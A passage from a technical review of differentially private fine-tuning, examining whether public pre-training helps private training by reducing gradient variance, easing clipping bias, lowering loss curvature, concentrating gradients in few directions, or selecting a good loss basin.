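All this assumes that the pre-trained model makes small errors on the private data. That is often false after a developer replaces the output layer. A new layer that starts at zero gives every class the same probability at first, and one that starts with random weights can do worse.

*Where to Begin?* (Nguyen, Wang et al., 2022) reports such cases in federated learning, in which many devices train a shared model without pooling their data. One task was to recognise handwritten characters from 62 classes, where guessing evenly gives a loss of ln 62 ≈ 4.13. A randomly initialised ResNet-18 started at a loss of 4.17, while the same network pre-trained on ImageNet started at 6.58. A loss that far above the guessing level means that the pre-trained model was confidently wrong about many characters, so its initial errors were larger than those of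 the untrained network. The pre-trained model still converged faster.

A random output layer also affects the layers below it. The gradient of the loss with respect to the features is (p − y)v, so training pushes the features of every class-1 example along v and those of every class-0 example the opposite way. When v is random, that direction has nothing to do with the classes, and training can change good features to suit a bad output layer. Starting with v = 0 avoids this only for the first step, because after one noisy update v contains privacy noise as well as signal.

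Clipping causes another problem if DP-SGD clips the whole network's gradient at once. Suppose an example's output-layer gradient has length 0.5 and its gradient for the earlier layers has length 2. The full gradient then has length 2.06, so clipping at C = 1 shrinks the useful output-layer part from 0.5 to 0.24.

Language models can sometimes be fine-tuned without a new layer. If a model was pre-trained to fill in missing words, a developer can present a classification task as a sentence with a gap and let the model choose between words that stand for the classes. *Large Language Models Can Be Strong Differentially Private Learners* (2021) finds that this improved private fine-tuning by 3–5% on SST-2, a dataset of film-review sentences labelled positive or negative. The paper attributes the improvement to the private task becoming more like the pre-training task. That similarity would make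 the initial errors smaller, but the result doesn't show how much the smaller errors contributed.

### Training the output layer first

Another solution is to start with linear probing and then fine-tune all the weights. Outside private training, *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (2022) found that this sequence gave the best average accuracy both in distribution (85.7%) and out of distribution (68.9%). *Differentially Private Image Classification by Learning Priors from Random Processes* (2023) used the same sequence in private training, with models pre-trained on synthetic images.

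In *Characterizing the Training Dynamics of Private Fine-Tuning with Langevin Diffusion*, Ke, Hou and colleagues (2025) argue that private full fine-tuning can distort pre-trained features because those features are mismatched with the random output layer. They prove, for simple two-layer networks, that linear probing before full fine-tuning can reduce the distortion.

An earlier version of this work, *On the Convergence of Differentially-Private Fine-tuning* (Ke, Hou and colleagues, 2024), shows how the trade-off arises in a two-layer linear network. For linear probing, the bound on the loss approaches γ + kσ² over time, where γ is the lowest loss any output layer could reach on the frozen features and k is the number of features. Good pre-training makes γ small, and the noise adds little because k is also small. The bound for full fine-tuning doesn't contain γ, since the features can change,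 but its noise term grows with the number of inputs. Linear probing therefore has the better bound when the features are good or the noise is strong. Both are upper bounds, so comparing them doesn't prove that one method beats the other.

Experiments with five network architectures mostly followed this pattern. The table gives test accuracy for two of them. The combined method used five of the ten passes over the data for linear probing and five for full fine-tuning. Ke and colleagues report the noise scale σ rather than ε.

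| Model and data | σ | Linear probing | Probing, then full | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet to CIFAR-10 | 0 (not private) | 82.4% | 95.5% | 96.8% |
| | 0.1 | 61.3% | 69.6% | 69.9% |
| | 0.3 | 61.1% | 66.1% | 53.3% |
| | 1.0 | 60.4% | 59.8% | 30.9% |
| MobileNet-v3, CIFAR-10 to STL-10 | 0 (not private) | 71.1% | 71.3% | 77.0% |
| | 0.5 | 69.3% | 72.0% | 62.0% |
| | 5.0 | 67.1% | 65.6% | 43.6% |

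The ResNet-50 result at σ = 0.3 is the best evidence for the distortion account. Five passes of full fine-tuning after probing ended 5 points above probing alone, while ten passes of full fine-tuning from a random output layer ended 8 points below it. So full fine-tuning could help despite the noise, provided that the output layer was already trained. The comparison is imperfect because the combined method also exposed the earlier layers to noise for half as long. At σ = 1.0 the combined method did about as well as probing, but Ke and colleagues used early stopping, which may have kept full fine-tuning from undoing what probing had achieved.

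In the table, linear probing with ResNet-50 lost 21 points between the non-private run and σ = 0.1, but only one more point when the noise became ten times as strong, so noise can hardly explain the first drop. Clipping is the likely cause, since the non-private run didn't clip. It may have caused the drop by shortening the gradients rather than by biasing them. With only three learning rates to choose from and ten passes over the data, the private runs may have moved too slowly.

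The theory can't settle that, because it leaves out clipping. Ke and colleagues model DP-SGD as continuous-time gradient descent with random noise. They show that a trained output layer can help private fine-tuning without changing the clipping bias. This is compatible with the variance explanation, since probing reduces the errors before the other layers start to learn, but they did not test that explanation.

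### Measurements of how much gradients disagree

The most direct comparison of pre-trained and random starts comes from the federated experiments of Nguyen and colleagues. In each round, every participating client trains the current model on its own data and sends back the change in the weights, Δᵢ. They measured the disagreement between m such updates as

gradient diversity = Σ‖Δᵢ‖² / ‖ΣΔᵢ‖².

Gradient diversity equals (1 + r²)/m, where r is the relative variance of the updates, defined as for gradients, and m is the number of clients. It is 1/m when the updates are identical and 1 when they have equal length and are at right angles to one another, as in the invented dataset with 100 separate directions. For a fixed number of clients, gradient diversity therefore measures relative rather than absolute variance, which makes it the more useful quantity here.

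Nguyen and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, which they split between clients so unevenly that most clients had images from only a few classes. The clients' updates were almost at right angles to one another when training started from random weights. Gradient diversity was clearly lower when training started from weights pre-trained on ImageNet, though they plot this over training without giving a number for the reduction. With pre-training, successive averaged updates also pointed in more similar directions early in training. Consistent with this, splitting the data unevenly reduced accuracy much less for pre-trained models, on both image and text tasks. They note that Zhao and colleagues had found no such benefit from pre-training in a 2018 study.

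How far this applies to DP-SGD depends on what counts as a record. If privacy protects each user's whole contribution, the algorithm clips client updates, and Nguyen and colleagues measured the relevant quantity. But if it protects individual photographs, the algorithm clips per-sample gradients, whose variance can behave differently. A client's update combines many steps on hundreds of images, averaging out much of their disagreement, so the remaining disagreement is mainly between clients with different classes.

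Nguyen and colleagues used neither clipping nor noise, so their accuracy gains aren't evidence that lower diversity helps private training. On all four datasets, the largest curvature of the loss at the start was also lower for their pre-trained models than for randomly initialized ones. The difference was large on CIFAR-10 (662 against 4,843) but small on text from the programming forum Stack Overflow (151 against 185). Noise does more damage where the loss curves sharply, and Bu and colleagues trace the slowdown in private training to the total curvature, so a benefit from pre-training need not come from lower diversity.

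*Pretrain-DPFL* (Jin, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) added differential privacy to federated training of image classifiers pre-trained on ImageNet. Its first version compared training from scratch, fine-tuning all the weights and tuning only the last layer, using four networks and three datasets. Tuning only the last layer was best in 11 of the 12 combinations. Full fine-tuning raised a ResNet20's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 66.6%, from 27.6% when trained from scratch, but it did slightly worse than training from scratch in four combinations. For example, a ResNet34 on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing pictures, reached 40.9% when trained from scratch, 37.9% with full fine-tuning and 73.0% with last-layer tuning.

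The two fine-tuning methods start from the same pre-trained features, so lower variance at the start can't by itself explain the 35-point gap between them. The number of weights that receive noise is a more natural explanation, because full fine-tuning of the ResNet34 adds noise to 21.3 million weights and last-layer tuning adds it to about 5,000. Without privacy noise, Nguyen and colleagues found the opposite ranking on CIFAR-10, with last-layer training much worse than training all the weights. The ranking with privacy noise isn't consistent either, as Jin and colleagues report in a 2025 revision with different settings that full fine-tuning does better than last-layer tuning with a ResNet20 on CIFAR-10.

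Jin and colleagues also compared the directions of successive global updates. These were nearly at right angles both for training from scratch and for full fine-tuning, but not for last-layer tuning. The updates contained privacy noise, and two independent noise vectors in hundreds of thousands of dimensions are nearly at right angles regardless of the gradients. The measurement shows that noise dominated the updates, as Jin and colleagues conclude, but it can't show whether the underlying gradients had become more alike. It is therefore not evidence that pre-training fails to align gradients unless most of the network is frozen.

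In the revised version, each client chooses between the fine-tuning methods by estimating the variance and mean squared length of its batch gradients during a few early steps. Jin and colleagues state that the variance is small enough to ignore compared with the mean squared length. This is the closest any of these studies comes to estimating gradient variance in private fine-tuning, but they give no values and no comparison with a random start. They also estimate the variance of batch gradients, which is lower than τ² because of the averaging.

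Other work measures related quantities. *Why Does Private Fine-Tuning Resist Differential Privacy Noise?* (2025) examines vision transformers, a type of image network, pre-trained on ImageNet and privately fine-tuned on part of CIFAR-10. It measures how well each layer's features separate the classes, and finds that under strict privacy, noise can considerably degrade the features if the training settings are poorly chosen. By the formula above, better separation should lower the output layer's relative gradient variance, but the paper does not measure gradients. *Large Language Models Can Be Strong Differentially Private Learners* finds that runs with a higher ratio of gradient signal to privacy noise at the start ended with better models. However, the ratio varied because of the batch size, which does not affect τ.

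No published study appears to have measured τ, or the relative variance of per-sample gradients, for the same network with and without pre-training and linked the difference to private accuracy. The claim that pre-training shrinks the variance therefore rests on the output-layer formula and the federated measurements. Existing methods would suffice for the missing experiment, because DP-SGD already computes every per-sample gradient. Researchers would have to retune C for each starting point and record the average gradient along with τ. Otherwise, they could mistake a general shrinking of the gradients for closer agreement between them.

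## Does pre-training help more by reducing variance or by making the added noise less harmful?

Pre-training may help by moving the model to a region where random noise raises the loss less, even if the gradients still vary across examples. The size of the increase depends on how sharply the loss curves. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 raises the loss by 0.5 on average along a direction of curvature 100, but by only 0.005 along a direction of curvature 1. DP-SGD adds equally strong noise in every direction, so the average increase is proportional to the sum of the curvatures. This sum is the trace of the Hessian H, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives, and Bu and colleagues base their account of private training on it.

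### The best possible step

Their analysis starts with how much one update g, with learning rate η, lowers the loss. To second order,

F(w) − F(w − ηg) ≈ ηGᵀg − ½η²gᵀHg,

where G is the average gradient ∇F(w). The update gains from pointing along the gradient and loses from curvature.

Let κ be the average clipping factor (the s of the earlier variance formula) and Σ the covariance matrix of the per-sample gradients, whose trace is τ². With C = 1, the average update is κG, its covariance is κ²Σ/B + σ²I/B², and the expected improvement is

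ηκ‖G‖² − ½η²[κ²GᵀHG + κ²tr(HΣ)/B + σ²tr(H)/B²].

An expression of the form aη − ½bη² reaches its maximum, a²/(2b), at η = a/b. Using that learning rate and dividing by B gives the best improvement per example:

½‖G‖⁴ / (B·GᵀHG + tr(HΣ) + σ²tr(H)/(Bκ²)).

This learning rate depends on the private data through G and H, so a developer could not use it in practice. It is useful only for comparing the best speeds that different kinds of training could reach.

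Every term in the denominator slows training. The first, B·GᵀHG, comes from curvature along the gradient, and it grows with the batch because larger batches mean fewer steps for the same number of examples. The second, tr(HΣ), is the gradient variance weighted by curvature, so disagreement between examples has little effect on training speed in flat directions. Ordinary SGD also has these two terms. The last term, the noise, appears only in private training, and Bu and colleagues call it the decelerator.

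In this invented example, the three terms are 1,000, 5,000 and 50,000. G and B stay fixed in the table while the other quantities change.

| Case | B·GᵀHG | tr(HΣ) | Noise term | Private speed, first row = 1 | Private speed as a share of ordinary speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 1,000 | 5,000 | 50,000 | 1 | 11% |
| Less harmful noise | 1,000 | 5,000 | 500 | 8.6 | 92% |
| Half the variance | 1,000 | 2,500 | 50,000 | 1.05 | 6.5% |
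| Both changes | 1,000 | 2,500 | 500 | 14 | 88% |

Halving the variance speeds up private training by less than 5% but ordinary training by 71%, so the relative gap between them widens. Reducing the noise term nearly closes the gap. Once the noise term is small, halving the variance speeds up private training by 63%, though ordinary training still gains slightly more.

### Variance also affects the noise term

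The 5% figure holds only if κ stays the same, but κ itself depends on the gradients. Bu and colleagues recommend normalising every gradient, which they call automatic clipping, so that κ is the average of 1/‖g‖. If all the gradients are equally long, 1/κ² is their squared length, ‖G‖² + τ². The noise term then becomes

σ²tr(H)(‖G‖² + τ²)/B.

When τ is much larger than ‖G‖, halving the variance in every direction nearly halves this term. In the example, the denominator would fall from 56,000 to about 28,500, which would make private training almost twice as fast. The same effect appeared in the invented dataset with 100 examples, where gradients that pointed in similar directions had a longer sum after normalisation. Bu and colleagues point out that a larger κ helps, but they treat it as a reason to choose one clipping method over another.

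Bu and colleagues' illustrative numbers for the two stages of training don't separate these effects either. They set σ² = 0.25, GᵀHG = 100 and tr(HΣ) = 20,000 for both stages, and lower tr(H)/κ² from 200 million in pre-training to 2 million in fine-tuning. With a batch of 100, private training would then run at about 6% of the ordinary speed in pre-training and 86% in fine-tuning. By keeping tr(HΣ) constant, they in effect assume that pre-training leaves the curvature-weighted variance unchanged, and the fall in tr(H)/κ² could come from a flatter loss or from a larger κ. In a footnote, they suggest that the variance does fall relative to GᵀHG as the model learns a common representation.

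A larger batch can bring private training close to ordinary speed without making good use of each example. With the pre-training values and a batch of 10,000, private training would reach 99.5% of the ordinary speed, but only because both would be slow. Each example would contribute about half as much as with a batch of 100. If σ is treated as fixed, the best private batch size is the one at which the noise term equals B·GᵀHG. This batch size is about 707 in the pre-training illustration and 71 in the fine-tuning one. At that size, private training gains as much per example as ordinary training with a batch twice as large.

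### Runs with clipping, noise or both

Bu and colleagues compared ordinary SGD with three variants: clipping only, noise only, and both together. Noise without clipping gives no privacy guarantee, but it helps to separate the two causes. They ran all four versions on four tasks:

- a ViT-Base, a vision transformer with 86 million weights, trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 at ε = 1
- a larger pre-trained vision transformer, ViT-Large, fine-tuned on CIFAR-100 at ε = 1
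- the language model GPT2-Large, trained from scratch on Python code at ε = 8
- a pre-trained GPT2-Large, fine-tuned to write restaurant descriptions at ε = 1.

Clipping had little effect on how fast the loss fell. Noise slowed training more when the model started from random weights than when it started from pre-trained ones. This fits the idea that pre-training makes the noise less harmful.

The learning rates complicate the comparison. Bu and colleagues tried only four. On both image tasks, they used the lowest rate without noise and the highest, ten times as large, with noise, so better rates may lie outside the range they searched. On Python code, they used a learning rate five times as large with clipping as without it. The larger rate could have compensated for shorter gradients but could not have corrected an error in their direction.

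They also tracked the terms of the formula while training a ViT-Base on CIFAR-100 at ε = 2, with a batch size of 500. The Hessian H for 86 million weights is far too large to construct, so they estimated its trace with Hutchinson's method, which averages vᵀHv over random vectors v. They used 100 vectors and computed each product without constructing H.

During fine-tuning, the trace fell quickly, and the noise term fell with it. When training started from scratch, the trace rose to a high value within five passes over the data and stayed there until about the fortieth pass before falling. Private training from scratch therefore made good progress at first and then slowed down. This evidence suggests that public pre-training helps mainly by taking the model through a long phase of high curvature before any noise is added, rather than by avoiding any special sensitivity to noise at a random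 starting point.

This evidence is more direct than the evidence for the variance explanation, because Bu and colleagues measured the relevant quantity in both stages. But curvature and gradient variance can fall for the same reason. For the two-class output layer described earlier, with features of length 1, the curvature from one example is p(1 − p) and the squared gradient length is (p − y)². Raising the probability of the correct class from 0.5 to 0.9 lowers the curvature from 0.25 to 0.09 and the squared gradient length from 0.25 to 0.01. The trace should therefore also fall if the variance explanation is right. When a model is confidently wrong, however, the curvature can be low while the squared gradient length is high. If the correct class has a probability of 0.1, the curvature is again only 0.09, but the squared gradient length is 0.81.

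If the public and private datasets have the same G, H and Σ, the formula also gives the best mixture of their gradients, with less weight on the noisier source. With equal batches, κ = 1 and the values in the first row of the table, public gradients should get 92% of the weight. With the noise term reduced to 500, they should get only 52%. Private data therefore becomes more useful later in training, once noise does less harm. Bu and colleagues simplify this into a switch from purely public to purely private training, which they used for their ImageNet-21k models.

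### Why the experiments disagree about clipping

The finding that clipping does little harm seems to contradict Xiao and colleagues, who argue that clipping bias can outweigh the noise. Their ResNet32 stalled when they clipped gradients without adding noise.

The formula can't answer this question, because it treats clipping as a uniform rescaling that preserves the direction of the average gradient. Without noise, κ cancels out, so clipping does no harm by assumption. This approximation fails in the two-example problem. At w = 0, the gradients are −2 and 6, so G = 2 and κ, the average of 1/2 and 1/6, is 1/3. The formula predicts an average update of κG = 0.67, but the clipped gradients are −1 and 1, which average to zero. Bu and colleagues acknowledge that the approximation requires little clipping bias, and they justify it with their experiments.

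However, both image runs and the restaurant run lasted only five to ten passes over the data, while the ResNet32 trained with clipping for 1,000. A model still far above the floor set by clipping bias may not show the effect yet. Clipping could therefore have little effect in the first ten passes and still determine the model's final performance.

Dadsetan and Rudzicz (2025), in *Re-examining low-rank adaptation for private LLM fine-tuning*, make this distinction between speed and final performance. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-base, a pre-trained language model, on film-review sentences, with clipping alone and with clipping plus noise. They tried clipping thresholds (C) of 0.1, 1 and 10, as well as automatic clipping. In all four settings, noise raised the validation loss at every checkpoint from step 50 to step 400. The gap was largest at step 50 or 100 and narrowed later, and at C = 10 the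 final losses were similar. Noise slowed training, but Dadsetan and Rudzicz point out that clipping may still contribute to differences in final performance.

The starting weights explain less of the disagreement, since Bu and colleagues trained from random weights on two of their four tasks. The clipping threshold is also unlikely to explain it, because Xiao and colleagues used thresholds that shortened most gradients, which is close to the normalisation that Bu and colleagues favour.

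Architecture is a better candidate. Xiao and colleagues used small convolutional networks and replaced batch normalisation, which mixes information between examples, with group normalisation, which handles each example separately. They found that this replacement alone suits the original design poorly. Moving the normalisation layers and changing the activation function, among other adjustments, roughly halved the gradient variance measure they plotted and made training with clipping much faster. Transformers already normalise each example separately, so they may suffer less from clipping even when trained from scratch. Nobody has tested this by running both architectures with the same data, threshold and number of passes.

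In an earlier paper with the same first author, *On the Convergence and Calibration of Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, Bu, Wang and colleagues (2021) analyse training in the limit of infinitely small learning rates. They prove that in this limit clipping can harm convergence but noise has no effect on it, because the noise cancels out over many tiny steps while the gradients add up. Similarly, in the formula for the expected improvement, the benefit of a step is proportional to η and the damage from noise is proportional to η².

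However, their limit keeps σ fixed as the number of steps grows. Under a fixed privacy guarantee, halving the learning rate and doubling the number of steps requires σ to grow by about √2, so the total noise doesn't change. The limit therefore doesn't show that noise is harmless at a given ε, and the 2024 paper notes that the best private models use large learning rates anyway.

### What limits training after pre-training

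Bu and colleagues' summary table lists noise as the major cause of lost performance in pre-training and clipping as the major cause in fine-tuning. The fine-tuning entry is hard to reconcile with their fine-tuning runs, in which clipping had little effect. It makes more sense as a description of the remaining loss, because even a modest clipping bias can become the largest problem left if pre-training removes most of the damage from noise.

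Two studies of pre-trained image models support that reading. Error feedback, which corrects clipping bias, recovered more than half of the accuracy that a private vision transformer had lost on CIFAR-100. Xu and colleagues tested their curvature-aware method with and without its noise-correction component. The component helped in most cases on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, but made a negligible difference when they fine-tuned a pre-trained model on CIFAR-10, where they say the noise was already small. A fixed setting that suppressed noise while increasing clipping bias did relatively well under strict privacy but hindered convergence as ε increased.

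Evidence from language models gives less support to the idea that clipping is the main problem. *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) compares matched runs of four models without privacy, with clipping only, and with DP-SGD at ε = 5. Clipping alone generally preserved task performance.

### When noise makes clipping worse

Runs that clip gradients but add no noise may underestimate the harm clipping does in private training, because noise can change the gradients that the algorithm clips. Rehn, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *On Optimal Hyperparameters for Differentially Private Deep Transfer Learning*, found signs of this when they tuned the clipping threshold, batch size and learning rate together. In their main experiments, they fine-tuned vision transformers pre-trained on ImageNet-21k, training only the output layer and the scale and bias of the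 normalisation layers, about 0.5–1.5% of the weights.

Rehn and colleagues often found that stricter privacy favours a larger threshold C, even though the noise grows in proportion to C. They explain that under strict privacy, the gradients become longer and more variable, especially for difficult examples. A small threshold then removes much of the signal from the examples that the model most needs to learn.

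They make the trade-off precise by finding the threshold that minimises the mean squared error between the noisy clipped sum and the true sum of a batch's gradients. Unless the best threshold equals the length of one of the gradients, it satisfies

C* = NᵀS / (NᵀN + σ²d),

where S is the sum of the gradients longer than C*, and N is the sum of the same gradients after scaling each to length 1. In the batch of three gradients used earlier, with lengths 5, 1 and 0.5, only the longest exceeds the best threshold. With σ = 1 and two weights, C* = 5/(1 + 2) = 1.67. Doubling σ alone would lower the best threshold to 0.5, the smallest value the theorem considers. But if the extra noise also left the model with a poorer fit, so that the longest gradient had length 20 instead of 5, C* would rise to 20/(1 + 8) = 2.2.

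Rehn and colleagues also compared a tuned threshold C with automatic clipping, which acts like a very small C. The table shows accuracy averaged over classes. SUN397 contains scenes in 397 categories, and Cassava contains photographs of plant diseases.

| Dataset | ε | Automatic clipping | Tuned threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| SUN397 | 0.5 | 40.3% | 43.0% |
| SUN397 | 8 | 65.0% | 66.0% |
| Cassava | 0.5 | 60.4% | 63.7% |
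| Cassava | 8 | 81.2% | 81.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.5 | 78.1% | 78.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8 | 84.6% | 84.7% |

A better clipping threshold improved results by up to 3.3 points under strict privacy but by at most one point at ε = 8. We can't measure the full harm of clipping from the table, since even the best threshold clips some gradients. But the results suggest that the effects of clipping and noise can't be fully separated, because stronger noise makes severe clipping more harmful.

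With the number of passes fixed, Rehn and colleagues found that stricter privacy favours smaller batches. This is consistent with the formula if σ depends on B, although with σ held fixed as B changes, the formula favours larger batches when σ is larger. An approximation in Bu and colleagues' appendix writes σ²/B as a term that doesn't depend on B plus 1/(2B). With strict privacy or little data, the first term dominates, so a larger batch barely reduces the noise term but still increases B·GᵀHG. Rehn and colleagues also found that the total noise over training, σ√T, hardly changed over a wide range of batch sizes when ε was small. Training also needed a minimum number of steps, about 20 in one CIFAR-100 experiment.

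Their comparison of two pre-trained models is relevant to the variance explanation. On SUN397 at ε = 0.25, the weaker model, ViT-Tiny, needed a larger clipping threshold than ViT-Base. Better features may explain this, if they make small thresholds less harmful by making gradients shorter or more alike. But both models learned from the same public images, and ViT-Base has about 17 times as many weights, so the difference may come from model size rather than the quality of pre-training. The pattern also disappeared when Rehn and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights. Gradients were longer on average, and large thresholds worked better for both easy and hard tasks.

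## What else could explain the gain from pre-training?

A pre-trained model might also tolerate noise better for reasons other than low curvature. Its gradients may lie in only a few directions, so that most of the noise does little harm. Public data may lead the model early in training to a good region of the loss landscape, which private training often misses. Or the pre-trained features may separate the private classes so well that even a very noisy output layer classifies correctly. None of these explanations involves gradient variance directly, although the last is closely related to it.

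### Gradients in few directions

In the worst case, the error of private training grows with √d, where d is the number of weights, even for convex losses, which have a single valley. The length of the noise also grows with √d. In *When Does Differentially Private Learning Not Suffer in High Dimensions?*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2022) prove that the number of weights matters much less if the gradient is large in only a few directions.

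To make this precise, choose k directions and remove the gradient's components along them. G_k is the greatest length that the rest of the average gradient can have at any weights, for the best choice of k directions. G₀ is therefore the limit on the whole gradient. If G_k ≤ G₀/k^c for some c above ½, then up to constants the final loss exceeds the lowest possible loss by at most

G₀D · (√(k·log(1/δ))/(εN) + 1/k^c),

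where N is the number of private records and D the distance from the starting weights to the minimum. The first term comes from the noise in the k main directions, and the second from the gradient outside them. Choosing the best k gives a bound that does not contain d:

G₀D · (√log(1/δ)/(εN))^(2c/(1+2c)).

Suppose εN/√log(1/δ) is 10,000 and c is 1. The best k is then about 740, and the bracket in the first formula is 0.004. If the gradient were equally large in 7 million directions, noise alone would bring the bracket to 0.26.

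The noise outside the main directions still moves the weights a long way, but it does harm only in directions where the loss slopes. The proof splits the remaining directions into blocks that double in size. From one block to the next, the drift from noise grows by a factor of √2 and the limit on the gradient falls by a factor of 2^c, so the harm shrinks only if c exceeds ½. The theorem assumes a known maximum gradient length and scales the noise to it, so this argument doesn't involve clipping. The bound is also proportional to D, the distance from the starting weights to the minimum, so starting closer lowers the bound even if the gradients are no more concentrated.

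Li and colleagues looked for this concentration in DistilRoBERTa, a small pre-trained language model. They fine-tuned about 7 million weights in its attention layers on the film-review task SST-2 at ε = 8. Over 2,000 steps they recorded the average clipped gradient before adding noise, then computed the principal components, the directions that account for most of the gradients' length. The k-th singular value, which measures the gradients' extent along the k-th component, fell roughly as k^(−0.6). They then repeated the fine-tuning, projecting each average gradient onto the top 10, 20 or 100 components but still adding noise in all 7 million dimensions. With 100 components, the model matched the accuracy of about 90% that it had reached without projection, compared with 92% without privacy.

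The exponent of 0.6 isn't comparable to the number in the theorem's condition, though it seems to satisfy that condition. G_k limits everything outside the top k directions together, whereas the fit describes one direction at a time. If the fit held for all 2,000 gradients, about a fifth of their total squared length would lie outside the top 100 components. The projection experiment is better evidence because it shows that the model can be fine-tuned without that fifth.

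However, the result depended on the set-up. When Li and colleagues replaced the fill-in-the-gap format with a random output layer, runs with 100 components ended near either 90% accuracy or 50% (chance), depending on the random seed. They suspect the random layer caused this and describe their evidence as an incomplete validation of the theorem. The theorem also requires the same k directions to work for all values of the model's weights. *Bypassing the Ambient Dimension* (2020) lets the directions change during training, but its algorithm uses public data to find them.

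Li and colleagues did not repeat the measurement on a randomly initialised model, and there is good evidence that low rank doesn't require pre-training. In *Spectral Gradient Orthogonalization Improves Differentially Private Training at Scale*, Shanmugam, Barnes and Taylor (2026) trained a WRN-16-4, a convolutional network with 2.7 million weights, from scratch and measured the effective rank of its gradient matrices. Effective rank is the square of the sum of the singular values divided by the sum of their squares, so a matrix with r equal singular values and the rest zero has effective rank r. At ε = 4, the effective rank was about 11 before DP-SGD added noise and about 197 afterwards.

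Low rank did not make private training work well. DP-SGD reached only 37.0–39.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with this network, regardless of batch size. The settings may be partly responsible, since the baseline of Knolle and colleagues, also trained from scratch, reached 67.1% at ε = 2.

Effective rank also differs slightly from what Li and colleagues measured. A gradient matrix can have low rank at every step while its main directions keep changing, and the gradients of a whole run would then cover many directions. *Large Scale Private Learning via Low-rank Reparametrization* (2021) draws this distinction. But two studies of ordinary training from scratch found concentration in a few directions over whole runs as well. In *Gradient Descent Happens in a Tiny Subspace* (2018), the gradient soon moved into a small subspace that changed only slowly. *Low Dimensional Landscape Hypothesis is True*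 (2021) extracted 15 directions from the first 30 epochs of training a ResNet8 on CIFAR-10. Retraining from scratch in those directions matched or beat the 83.8% accuracy of ordinary SGD.

The largest components of a gradient may not be the most useful ones for training. *Accelerating Neural Network Training Along Sharp and Flat Directions* (2025) restricted training to the directions of highest curvature, with which gradients align most. The training loss stopped falling under this restriction, but it fell just as in ordinary SGD when training used only the remaining directions. Li and colleagues used different directions, which came from a completed run and so already reflected where training would go.

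Noise in the weaker directions still does harm after pre-training. Dadsetan and Rudzicz treated each layer's noisy gradient in RoBERTa as a low-rank matrix plus random noise, and shrank the singular values that the noise had inflated. This made fine-tuning converge faster, and it doesn't weaken the privacy guarantee because it uses only the noisy gradient. Shanmugam and colleagues saw a larger effect when they fine-tuned a whole ViT-Small on CIFAR-100 with a batch size of 4,096. DP-SGD reached 79.5%, while a method that sets all the singular values of the noisy update to about 1 reached 89.3%. But a private version of the standard optimiser Adam, which makes no use of low-rank structure, reached 89.7%, so the gain may have little to do with the structure of the gradients.

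### Choosing a basin

A neural network's loss has many valleys, or basins, of different depths. In *Why Is Public Pretraining Necessary for Private Model Training?*, Ganesh, Haghifam and colleagues (2023) suggest that training first selects a basin and then descends inside it, and that privacy makes the selection especially difficult. They proposed this partly because pre-training improves private text generation far more than non-private text generation, and the usual benefits of transferring knowledge between tasks seemed too small to explain the difference.

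They construct a problem in which this happens. The weights have two parts, θ₁ with p⁴ entries and θ₂ with p entries, and each example has matching parts d₁ and d₂. The loss is

ℓ₁(θ₁; d₁) + p · q(θ₁) · ℓ₂(θ₂; d₂).

Here ℓ₁ is half the squared distance between θ₁ and d₁, so minimising it means estimating the average d₁. ℓ₂ does the same for θ₂ on a much smaller scale, with a constant subtracted so that it is never positive. The factor q is 1 when θ₁ lies in a region S that contains the best θ₁, and 0 far away from S. Training starts at θ₁ = 0, where q = 0, so the gradient contains no information about θ₂ until θ₁ comes close to S.

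Estimating an average in m dimensions from n examples gives an error of about 1/n without privacy and m/(ε²n²) + 1/n with differential privacy. Ganesh and colleagues allow p public and p² private examples, with ε = 1, which gives the following errors, ignoring constants and logarithms.

| Data | Error on θ₁ (p⁴ weights) | Error on θ₂ (p weights, loss multiplied by p) |
|---|---|---|
| p public examples, no privacy | 1/p | 1 |
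| p² private examples, ε = 1 | 1 | 1/p |

For instance, with p = 100, 100 public examples reduce the error on θ₁ to 0.01 but leave an error of 1 on θ₂. The 10,000 private examples do the reverse.

Pre-training takes one gradient step on the public data, which moves θ₁ to the average public d₁ and therefore, with high probability, into S. DP-SGD then fits θ₂ to the private data. Its noise also moves θ₁, but the scale of fine-tuning is so small that θ₁ stays in S. The total error is about 1/p.

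The theorem covers more than DP-SGD. Any private algorithm that has only the private examples has constant error on some data distribution, as does any algorithm, private or not, that has only the public ones. A second theorem allows unlimited public data from a different distribution. For example, every public d₂ can be zero, in which case the public data provide no information about θ₂ but still lead θ₁ into S.

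The word "necessary" in the title is too strong. In the first theorem, either p² public examples or enough private ones would be sufficient alone. Ganesh and colleagues prefer the reading that a little public data can greatly reduce the amount of private data needed. They also prove the same separation for a quadratic loss on a bounded set of weights. That loss has only one basin, so the result depends on an early task with very many dimensions, not on a choice between basins.

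The evidence that real networks behave this way comes from three experiments. In the first, Ganesh and colleagues treated 2,000 CIFAR-10 images as public and trained on them for 200 passes, varying how many passes came before private training and how many came after. Accuracy was highest when all 200 came before, although increasing the number beyond about 100 helped only a little. They saw the same trend with public images from another dataset. But public training at the end could also have lowered accuracy by overwriting what the model had learned from the private images.

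The second experiment avoids this problem because it uses no public data. Ganesh and colleagues reduced the noise in either the first or the last pass of private training, at the same overall ε. Accuracy was higher when they reduced it in the first pass than in the last, at 54.0% versus 52.0% for ε = 8 and 49.6% versus 48.0% for ε = 3. At ε = 1, the difference was within the variation between runs. For convex losses, reducing noise at the end helps more, so the result suggests that early steps have a special role. However, a gain of at most two points is small compared with the usual gain from pre-training.

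It also seems to conflict with Bu and colleagues' finding that private training from scratch makes good progress at first and slows down later. Both could be right if the early steps lower the loss but lead into a poor basin.

In the third experiment, they trained a speech recogniser on LibriSpeech, a collection of recorded speech, in three ways: without privacy, privately from scratch, and privately after public training on a tenth of the data. They then computed the loss at weights interpolated between the three models. The pre-trained private model lay in the same low-loss basin as the non-private one, while a hill of higher loss separated both from the model trained privately from scratch. A second non-private model would have been a useful control. If a hill had also separated the two non-private models, the hill around the model trained privately from scratch would be weak evidence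 about noise. That model also took 20,000 noisy steps, while the pre-trained one took 1,000, so it had more opportunity to drift away.

### Near-perfect features

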